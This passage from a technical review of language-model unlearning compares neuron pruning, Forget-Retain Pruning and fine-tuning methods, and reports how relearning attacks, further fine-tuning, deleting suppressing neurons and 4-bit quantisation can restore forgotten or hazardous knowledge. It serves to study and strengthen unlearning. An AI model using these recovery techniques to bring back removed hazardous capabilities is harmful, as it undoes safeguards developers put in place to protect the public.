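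Some of the recovery came from certain late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer but did so less once that score had already fallen. For layers in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. In the example above, deleting neuron A lowers the score of "Paris" by 3 points to 1, and a 70% recovery in later layers would raise it to 3.1.

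Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes backup components to develop. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so it may well occur in current models too.

A backup component can look unimportant until the component it replaces is gone, so selective pruning measures the activations again after each round. But the new measurements reveal a backup neuron only if it has become more active on the forget set than on the retain set. They would miss a layer that compensates by suppressing the answer less than before. It is uncertain how much this matters for unlearning, because McGrath and colleagues temporarily replaced the output of whole layers, while pruning permanently deletes scattered neurons.

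### Whether localisation finds the right neurons

Localisation means identifying the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. It is hard to test because nobody knows where a model stores what it learned in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting information themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant, and planted each in a separate copy of a model by training only the output weights of a small random set of neurons.

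Five localisation methods were then tested on finding the neurons that stored the sentence. All five did far better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and Hard Concrete could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models.

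Planted sentences may be easier to find than ordinary memories, which are not confined to a few neurons. Chang and colleagues therefore also deleted neurons to see whether the model would lose passages it had memorised in its original training. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after they deleted 0.5% of the neurons in each layer of Pythia-6.9B:

| How they chose the neurons | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
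|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming, another learned selection | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Gradients at several points, as in DEPN | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| At random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

This direct evidence about pruning is mixed. The choice of neurons clearly matters, since random deletion did almost nothing. But the methods that erased most of the target also did the most damage to other passages. Even after the best deletion, the model probably still predicted about 40% of the target's tokens correctly, though some of these would be easy to guess from the context.

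Activations, which selective pruning uses, did worse than gradients in both columns. The comparison is somewhat unfair to selective pruning, because the activation method in the table used only the target passage, with no retain set for comparison. A retain set would probably have reduced the damage to other passages, but it might not have helped find more of the target.

Chang and colleagues also tried deleting one neuron at a time and ranking the neurons by the effect. Deleting the top neurons together didn't give the best results, even though this ranking takes a lot of computation and seems like the most direct evidence possible. They suggest that the learned methods did better because those methods consider many neurons at once.

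The other tests of localisation edited or trained weights instead of deleting neurons. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to find where the model GPT-J stores 652 facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model can no longer give the answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, about which city the Space Needle is in, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The layers whose restored activations bring the probability back presumably store the fact.

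If tracing identifies the layers that store a fact, those layers should also be the best place to overwrite it. Hase and colleagues tested this by using an editing method called ROME in different layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%. In the layer that ROME normally edits, editing worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

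Overwriting a fact is a different task from deleting it, so this result may not contradict Chang and colleagues. ROME writes a strong new answer into the network, and the model can give that answer even if the old one is still stored elsewhere. Its average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Deletion adds no new answer, so it can work only if it removes something the old answer depends on. However, Hase and colleagues also tried edits meant to erase a fact without replacing it, and found no clear connection with causal tracing. Only one of their other variations on the task showed such a connection.

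A method's success in changing a model's output is therefore poor evidence that it found the right location in the network. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example in which an edit's effect seemed to confirm a location that was clearly wrong. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods that train only selected weights. As summarised in *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), it found that successful unlearning does not depend causally on training the weights that localisation selects.

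Guo and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from how researchers choose which parts of a model to change. Methods such as causal tracing identify parts that affect the output, so they tend to select the later stage, which extracts the answer and is shared by many facts. Damaging this stage can leave the fact retrievable with a prompt in another format. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the layers that look up the fact. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations in each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

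They then fine-tuned only these layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, for example training the models to answer that basketball players play golf. Compared with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by output tracing, this made the original answer harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or further training. It also changed what the inner layers represented. Output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

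This suggests that the right location matters if the aim is lasting removal and not just a different answer. Pruning may miss that location because activity scores don't distinguish the two stages. A neuron that helps write out the names of cities may be as active on questions about Paris as one that looks up where the Eiffel Tower is. But Guo and colleagues never deleted neurons, and finding the lookup layers required manual analysis. The classifiers also worked only for facts that fall into a few categories, such as three sports, which rules out phone numbers and most other personal details.

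Boglioni and colleagues also planted information, on a larger scale, by training models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on invented people's personal details. They divided the people into six groups, and each group's data could change only its own 5% of the weights in most of the network. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the researchers could check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. They report that current methods are "highly imprecise" even when their outputs look good, and that attacks can bring the details back. Simple gradient-based training erased the details well and resisted these attacks when they applied it only to the correct weights.

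Precise removal is therefore possible when someone knows where the information is, but nobody knows this for an ordinary model. The design is also poorly suited to testing the deletion of neurons, because the researchers assigned individual weights to the groups at random. Only about 5% of a typical neuron's weights belong to any one group, so deleting the neuron would remove mostly weights outside that group. The design would be a fairer test of methods that prune individual weights, such as Forget-Retain Pruning.

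### Neurons that suppress the answer

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop giving an answer without touching the neurons that store it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each neuron helps or hinders the forgotten answer y to a question x:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

The value is positive if the neuron's activation makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. If unlearning had erased the fact, the positive values should have shrunk. With most of the fine-tuning methods examined, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, the negative values grew in magnitude more than the positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

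In the earlier example, this would be like training the network so that neuron C is active whenever someone asks about the Eiffel Tower, even without an instruction in the prompt. Neurons A and B would still favour "Paris", but C would cancel most of their effect. This could explain why some unlearned models score below chance on multiple-choice questions.

The measurement has a weakness in that it depends on the model's confidence. When a model chooses between two answers, the gradient of P is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.09 at a probability of 90% and 0.24 at 40%. A drop in confidence from 90% to 40% could therefore more than double all the values, positive and negative, without creating any new suppressing neurons. However, Yang and colleagues have some independent support for their explanation. When they added a penalty to the training that stops the negative values from growing,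 the forgotten facts generally came back less readily after further training.

They did not test pruning, which can't build new suppressing neurons because it only removes terms from the sum. But deleting a neuron can change the activations in later layers, so an existing neuron might begin to suppress the answer. Pruning could also undo this kind of unlearning. If a developer had trained neuron C to hide the answer, anyone with the weights could delete C, and the score for "Paris" would rise from 1 back to 4.

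## Whether the forgetting survives further training and compression

Prompting gives the weakest protection when the weights are released, because anyone who has them can leave out the prompt or filter. A provider that keeps the weights but sells fine-tuning can leave its instruction in place, although a customer might train the model to ignore it.

Pruning is harder to reverse, but people who download models routinely fine-tune them on their own data or compress them to fit on smaller machines. Either step can bring back forgotten material, even if nobody intends it to.

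### Why a deleted neuron stays deleted

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight whose gradient is always zero never moves. The following derivation comes from none of the studies of pruning, but needs only the chain rule. Take a feed-forward neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights u. For an input z, its activation is h = σ(w·z + b), and it adds hu to the layer's output. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output,

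$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = h\,g \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (g\cdot u)\,\sigma'(w\cdot z+b)\,z \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (g\cdot u)\,\sigma'(w\cdot z+b)$$

Selective pruning sets a neuron's input weights w, bias b and output weights u to zero. The gradient for u is then zero because it is proportional to the activation, σ(0), which is zero for ReLU and GeLU. The gradients for w and b are zero because they are proportional to u. This is true for any text, including the forget set, so common optimisers leave the weights at zero throughout further training. Weight decay doesn't change them either, because shrinking zero leaves it at zero. The same reasoning covers the attention neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots delete, because they also set the weights on both sides to zero.

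Pruning needs to delete both a neuron's input weights and its output weights. If someone deleted only the output weights, the neuron would still respond to the same inputs, so its activation h would not be zero and ordinary training could rebuild the connection.

If a pruned model recovers a skill during ordinary fine-tuning, it must do so through the neurons that remain. This is quite possible, because selective pruning spares neurons that are important for both the forget and retain datasets, and backup components can take over from deleted ones.

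The derivation does not carry over to low-rank adapters, a popular way to fine-tune with less memory. An adapter freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. All neurons in the layer share the numbers in B, so updates that benefit other neurons also give the deleted neuron new output weights. In attention layers, and in feed-forward layers with GeLU, its input weights can then change too. With ReLU, the neuron usually keeps outputting zero, because programs treat the slope at zero as zero. An attacker could also replace the zeros with small random numbers before training. In either case, the neuron returns without its old weights, so it adds capacity to the network but does not bring back old knowledge.

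Single weights are less well protected. If a layer computes y_i as the sum of W_ij x_j over its inputs, the gradient of one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,x_j$$

which doesn't depend on the weight itself. A single zeroed weight can therefore grow back as soon as its input x_j is active on the training text.

### A concept that returned after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted neurons, retrained the models and looked for where the lost concept returned. They first fine-tuned three small models, including DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the top half to zero, and repeated the fine-tuning. The table shows F1 scores for marking names of all kinds,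 where 1 is perfect. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained it almost at once. The concept also moved between layers, as the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9% and the fourth layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before pruning responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after two epochs. Neurons that came to represent the concept tended to have responded to related words before, though Lo and colleagues warn that this link is not firmly established.

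The pruned model's recovery after retraining is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it seems, because the retraining data contained place names with the correct labels, and the original fine-tuning took only three epochs. To show that the model had retained knowledge, the experiment needed a comparison with an equally damaged model that had never learned the task. The experiment does show that a network can relearn a concept with other neurons. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did far more harm than deleting the chosen ones, so the ranking evidently missed many neurons that mattered. The paper also doesn't say whether the zeroed weights stayed at zero during retraining.

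### Forget-Retain Pruning

Chen and colleagues designed Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) to resist relearning. It deletes single weights, and it selects them partly by whether later training is likely to rebuild them. For the weight W_ij, which carries input j to output i, it calculates two importance scores:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon} \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

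Here x_j^f and x_j^r are the typical sizes of input j on the forget set and the retain set. F is high for a large weight whose input is active mainly on the forget set, and R is high for a large weight whose input is active mainly on the retain set. Within each row of the matrix (all the weights that feed one output), the program ranks the weights by F, by R and by size, with the highest value getting the highest rank. It combines the three ranks:

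$$S_{ij} = \text{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\text{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\text{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

and deletes the weights with the highest S, by default the top 3% of each row in the feed-forward layers. The constant β sets the penalty for weights that matter to the retain set, and λ the preference for large weights. The program collects the activity figures from 400 passages of 256 tokens.

Here is an invented row of four weights, with β = 0.15 and λ = 0.1:

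| Weight | Size | Input on forget set | Input on retain set | F | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 3.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.95 |
| C | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0007 | 1.95 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0.70 |

FRP would delete A first. C's input is the most specific to the forget set, but the weight is so small that deleting it would achieve little. Selective pruning has no safeguard against such ineffective deletions.

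Such deletions should last because the gradient of a deleted weight is g_i x_j. If input j is near zero on the retain set, training on that text gives the weight almost no gradient, so it stays near zero. Chen and colleagues call this argument local and first-order. Training elsewhere in the network may eventually make input j active, and an attacker who has some of the forgotten text can activate it directly.

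### How much came back

To test this, they made two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, unlearn TOFU authors, then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one epoch on the forget and retain sets together. The table gives extraction strength before and after this fine-tuning, averaged over three sizes of forget set, and general ability before fine-tuning.

| Method | 1B: extraction strength | 1B: ability | 3B: extraction strength | 3B: ability |
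|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.064 → 0.082 | 0.658 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.054 → 0.755 | 0.664 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.082 → 0.281 | 0.663 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 → 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.187 → 0.443 | 0.589 |
| FRP, β = 0 | 0.055 → 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.068 → 0.147 | 0.499 |
| FRP, β = 0.15 (1B) or 0.05 (3B) | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.093 → 0.195 | 0.555 |

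(The paper's appendix lists the results behind the β = 0 row under β = 0.05, so one of the labels must be wrong.)

On the smaller model, selective pruning held up better than any of the fine-tuning methods. On the larger one, NPO did better than selective pruning, as the model forgot more initially, recovered less and kept more general ability. Training on the retain set alone gave similar results, raising the larger model's extraction strength from 0.187 to 0.299 after selective pruning but only from 0.082 to 0.108 after NPO.

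On both models, less of the forgotten material returned after FRP than after any other unlearning method, but FRP was still far from matching a retrained model. With β = 0.15 on the smaller model, extraction strength rose by 0.102, about 15 times the retrained model's rise of 0.007. FRP also did considerable damage to general ability. On the larger model, its two versions lowered general ability to 0.499 and 0.555, while NPO and RMU left it about where it was in the retrained model.

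A damaged model might resist relearning simply because it can do less, so Chen and colleagues also compared models of equal general ability. Models treated with FRP recovered between 1.9 and 4.9 times less than those treated with RMU. When FRP and selective pruning deleted the same number of weights, extraction strength rose by 0.067 after FRP and by 0.173 after selective pruning, but FRP also left the model with lower general ability (0.434 against 0.539). The table allows a fairer comparison on the smaller model, where FRP with β = 0.15 and selective pruning leave almost the same ability. Extraction strength then rises by 0.102 and 0.113 respectively, so most of FRP's advantage disappears. The advantage remains substantial on the larger model.

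More of the forgotten material returned after selective pruning than after FRP, even though FRP's deleted weights can regrow when the forget set is in the training data. The pruned neurons could not have regrown if Chen and colleagues zeroed both sides of each one, as the original method does. In that case, what a method leaves in the network seems to matter more than whether the deleted parts can regrow.

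Longer training on the forget set brings back much more of it. In a test on the smaller model with the largest forget set, FRP slowed the recovery but didn't prevent it. After ten epochs, extraction strength was 0.752 for FRP, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The retrained model reached 0.365, because it was learning the forget set for the first time.

The results for hazardous knowledge look different at first. Chen and colleagues unlearned WMDP's computer security questions from two models and then trained them on the retain set only:

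| Model and method | Security questions | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0.583 → 0.581 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RMU | 0.479 → 0.552 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, selective pruning | 0.515 → 0.513 | 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, FRP | 0.429 → 0.417 | 0.668 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 0.446 → 0.430 | 0.586 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 0.270 → 0.424 | 0.574 |
| Zephyr-7B, selective pruning | 0.414 → 0.407 | 0.572 |
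| Zephyr-7B, FRP | 0.344 → 0.376 | 0.533 |

The extra training barely changed the results of selective pruning, but selective pruning had removed little knowledge. FRP removed more, and most of it stayed removed, but Qwen's MMLU score fell by 12 points. Even then, the model answered far more of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly than the 25% expected from guessing. These tests did not include training on hazardous text, which is presumably how someone would try to recover the knowledge.

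### Predicting recovery without an attack

Running relearning attacks takes time, so Chen and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the outcome from the weights. An earlier proposal used the distance between the original and the unlearned weights, on the theory that a model that has moved further has more difficulty getting back. Their own score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), asks where the weights changed. If D contains the squared change in every weight,

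$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of numbers are proportional and near 0 if the large values in one coincide with small values in the other. FRAG is therefore high if the changes are concentrated in weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.

Adding random noise to Qwen's feed-forward weights moved them almost as far as FRP had (404 against 443), but accuracy on the security questions fell only from 0.583 to 0.562. Judged by distance, the two edits would seem similarly robust, although the noise removed hardly anything. FRAG separates them clearly, at 0.39 for the noise and 9.20 for FRP (both multiplied by 100).

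Across 30 unlearned TOFU models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rise in extraction strength, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. FRAG uses the same importance scores as FRP, so it might favor models unlearned with FRP, but its correlation was still −0.74 without those models. Computing FRAG takes 25 seconds on the smaller Llama model, while the shortest attack takes about half an hour.

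FRAG mostly distinguishes pruning from fine-tuning, though, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks fine-tuning methods only coarsely. It can also wrongly rank pruning above fine-tuning. On the 3-billion-weight model, FRAG was several hundred times higher for selective pruning than for NPO, yet the NPO model recovered less of what it had forgotten. A developer could use FRAG to discard weak candidates, but would still need to test the rest with attacks.

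### Why fine-tuning methods give way so easily

Deeb and Roger use a stricter test. They divide the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, and unlearn both. They then train the model on the first part and test it on the second, so any answers it recovers must have survived in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery rates above 88% for leading fine-tuning methods.

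In the table above, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the security questions by 17.6 points, and further training restored 15.4 of them, also about 88%. FRP lowered the score by 10.2 points, and further training restored 3.2, or 31%. These figures come from training on the retain set only, and nobody appears to have run Deeb and Roger's test on a pruned model.

Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less along the minor ones. Their simplified theory gives the share recovered along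 direction k after T steps of relearning as

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ_k²T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning recovers 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3% in the same number of steps.

They therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. In Deeb and Roger's relearning test on WMDP's security questions, accuracy with ordinary RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original model's 57.6%. Making only this change to RMU hardly helped (53.9% after relearning). The best combination paired the change with a different unlearning loss and an earlier technique that also removes dominant directions from the gradients. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 31.6% after relearning, and MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.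 Without the new change, the same combination reached 37.2% after relearning, so the earlier technique accounts for much of the improvement.

This method evidently makes forgetting last longer without deleting weights. The two studies use different models and attacks, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether it is more durable than FRP. But it resisted training on related hazardous facts and removed almost no general knowledge, while FRP was tested only against training on harmless text and removed a lot of it.

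Further training on harmless text can restore forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues found that this depends more on shared sentence form than on shared subject matter, which earlier research had considered the cause. They made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained some copies on other questions about the same authors and others on questions in the same form about different authors. They tested whether each copy could again name a forgotten author from a birthplace and date of birth. When the forgetting had been done with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored no names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions in the same form restored names within a few steps.

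In a Harry Potter test, training on Latin filler text restored about as much forgotten knowledge as training on passages about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues explain the TOFU result by showing that questions in the same form produce similar activations and gradients, so training on one also changes the weights used for the other. To prevent this, they paraphrase the forget set into many forms before unlearning. They did not test pruning. FRP should tend to spare inputs that respond to a shared sentence form, because they are active on both TOFU datasets, but the knowledge attached to those inputs would then also remain.

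Further training on related text can still be the greater threat to unlearning when the subject is hazardous. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a method of unlearning by fine-tuning. After unlearning with this method, training on harmless documents raised the probability of correct answers to biology questions by at most 0.1 points. For every method in the comparison, training on related hazardous text was at least as strong as any other attack.

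### Why rounding can restore forgotten text

Quantisation is a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a small number of values. With N bits, a common rule is

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right) \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is taken over a block of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With 4 bits the step Δ is 0.1, so a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. If unlearning had changed that weight to 0.33, it would also become 0.3, and the change would be gone. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two weights become 0.319 and 0.331, so the change survives.

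Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that quantization can undo unlearning in practice. Fine-tuning methods usually unlearn in very small steps to protect the model's other abilities, with learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B. The table gives the word overlap between a model's continuation of passages from the Harry Potter books and the real text. Both unlearning methods in the table include a term that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

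| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding the unlearned models' weights to 4 bits brought back most of the text without training or access to the books. A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so rounding restored only what the unlearned models still contained. For unlearning methods that protect general ability, the average share of the targeted knowledge still present rose from 21% to 83% after rounding. Two more advanced rounding techniques gave similar results on news articles.

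*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that for gradient ascent and NPO with training on the retain set, fewer than 1% of the updated weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step. A smaller change can still cross a rounding boundary if the weight was already close to one, but rounding erases most such changes.

Zhang and colleagues propose making larger updates, but only to the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With gradient ascent, this kept the overlap at about 16 both before and after rounding. The method is hard to tune, however, and in one combination the model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

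Rounding a pruned model's weights to fewer bits should not restore the deleted ones. Pruning sets them to zero, and zero divided by Δ is zero, so they stay at zero whatever the number of bits. But rounding also shifts the remaining weights slightly. If knowledge survives in them, these shifts could in principle make it easier or harder to retrieve.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether forgetting achieved by pruning survives quantisation. Chen and colleagues report no quantised versions of their pruned models. The nearest evidence comes from *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), whose method makes large changes to the output weights of feed-forward layers but doesn't delete them. Rounding to 4 bits barely changed the forgetting in Llama-2-7B, left it unchanged in Gemma-7B and strengthened it in Qwen2-7B. Concentrating an edit in a small part of the network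 is not enough by itself to make the forgetting survive. *TULIP* (2026) describes a very local edit that withstood 8-bit rounding but weakened at 4 bits.

Pruning a model to compress it, rather than to make it unlearn, can undo unlearning done by another method. In *TRACE* (2026), deleting half the weights of a model unlearned with NPO lowered its perplexity on the forgotten text from 16.07 to 5.07, meaning the model again predicted that text much better.

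A low memory score for a pruned model after rounding would be convincing only beside scores for the original and retrained models rounded in the same way, because rounding also lowers some memory scores by making a model less accurate. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), a comparison based on 150 unlearned models, found that extraction strength and word overlap fell in many of them after 4-bit rounding.

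## What can be proved about each method

A test can show that unlearning failed, but a model that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one. A proof would cover all possible tests. Researchers have such proofs for some simple models, but none for selective pruning or prompting in an ordinary language model. Neither method is likely to get one, because of how unlearning is defined.

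### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, D_f the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Because training involves chance, A can produce many different models from the same data. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

$$P\big(U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T\big) = P\big(A(D \setminus D_f) \in T\big)$$

The right-hand side describes a model retrained without the forget set. T can stand for any property, such as "the 500th weight is positive" or "the model completes this phone number". Exact unlearning means that every property is equally likely in unlearned and retrained models.

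Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. With U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained one, the guarantee is that for every T,

$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in T) + \delta \qquad P(R \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in T) + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely a property can be in unlearned models than in retrained ones, or vice versa, and delta (δ) allows a small extra difference. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, a property that 1% of retrained models have can occur in at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. If δ is 1, the inequalities hold for any two procedures, so they guarantee nothing.

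Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted this definition from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. They call an unlearning method with such a guarantee "certified removal". (A different Guo wrote *Mechanistic Unlearning*.)

Bringing a model's weights close to those of a model retrained without an example isn't enough to hide that the example was used. Suppose a model has one weight for each possible training example, and the weight is zero unless the example was in the training data. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the model was trained on the example.

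### How certified removal gets its proof

Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear models with a convex loss. The loss of such a model is shaped like a bowl, and training finds its single lowest point, w*. Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly and moves the lowest point. The method estimates the new lowest point in one step:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's share of the loss, and H describes how sharply the remaining bowl curves.

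For example, suppose the model is a single number w, the loss on an example y is ½(w − y)², and the examples are 2, 4 and 9. Training gives their average, 5. To delete the 9, the method calculates Δ = 5 − 9 = −4. The two remaining examples each contribute a curvature of 1, so H is 2, and the new value is 5 − 4/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4, which is exactly what retraining would give.

The step is exact in this case because the bowl has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, a common way to sort examples into two classes, the curvature varies and the step misses slightly. The gradient would be zero at the true lowest point, so its size at w⁻ measures the error. Guo and colleagues prove that

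$$\|\nabla L(w^-)\| \le \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

where n is the number of examples, C limits the gradient of a single example, γ limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is ¼. With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.01.

Even a tiny error might reveal something about the deleted example, so the method hides it with noise by adding a random term b·w to the loss during the original training. If unlearning leaves a small gradient u instead of zero, the resulting model still exactly minimizes the loss that has b − u in place of b. When the noise is large enough compared with u, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer can't reliably tell an unlearned model with a small error from a retrained model without one.

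For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the error limit. Each deletion adds to the total error, and once the total is too large for the noise to hide, the operator has to retrain. On a dataset of scene photographs, a model that could handle more than 10,000 deletions without retraining had an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for one that could handle none.

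Guo and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews, using the language model RoBERTa to turn each review into a list of numbers. A deletion took 0.07 seconds, while training took 61.5 seconds. The deletion changed only a linear classifier on top of RoBERTa, so the guarantee assumes that RoBERTa itself learned from public text that nobody wants to remove.

The proof doesn't apply to the language model underneath. The model's loss has many low points instead of one, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them, so there is no w* to start from. Nobody has a useful limit on how fast the curvature changes, and developers don't normally add the noise that the proof requires. H would also need a row and a column for every weight, or 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Guo and colleagues list non-convex models as an unsolved problem.

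### Certified unlearning for neural networks

Several groups have since worked on that problem. Ren and colleagues describe methods that approximate the same kind of step in deep networks, sometimes only for the most important weights, and others that fine-tune with noise. Many of the proofs for these methods depend on conditions that are hard to check for a real network. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyses gradient ascent, but in networks far simpler than a language model.

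Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, need no assumptions about the loss. One version of their method works like this:

1. Scale down the trained model, if necessary, so that the length of its whole list of weights is at most C₀.
2. Train it on the retain set, with a limit on the size of each gradient, and add random noise to every weight at each step.
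3. Once the guarantee holds, continue with ordinary training on the retain set.

After the first step, any two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Each noisy step makes it harder to tell which of them the process started from, and eventually a model that trained on the forget set becomes nearly indistinguishable from one that didn't. The ordinary training at the end can't undo this, because it never uses the forget set.

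The guarantee compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, rather than with one that has only been retrained. The definition Koloskova and colleagues use permits this because it allows any comparison procedure that never has access to the forget set.

They tested the method on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and deleted 10% of the training data. The larger classifier needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. In a harder test with 100 image classes, they kept a pretrained network fixed and applied unlearning only to three layers on top of it. Unlearning then took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

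They take the quick recovery after the noisy steps as a sign that the model keeps useful information from its original training. This is doubtful for the run they describe in most detail. The learning rate was 0.01 and the penalty on large weights was 50, so each step halved the existing weights before adding anything new. After 30 steps, the original weights would have shrunk to less than a billionth of their starting values.

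The same run shows why the method is hard to scale up. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight, so one step's noise over 20,000 weights had a length of about 35. The model's weights, after being scaled down, had a length of at most 20. With the same settings and 7 billion weights, the noise would have a length of about 21,000. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that very large models are a challenge.

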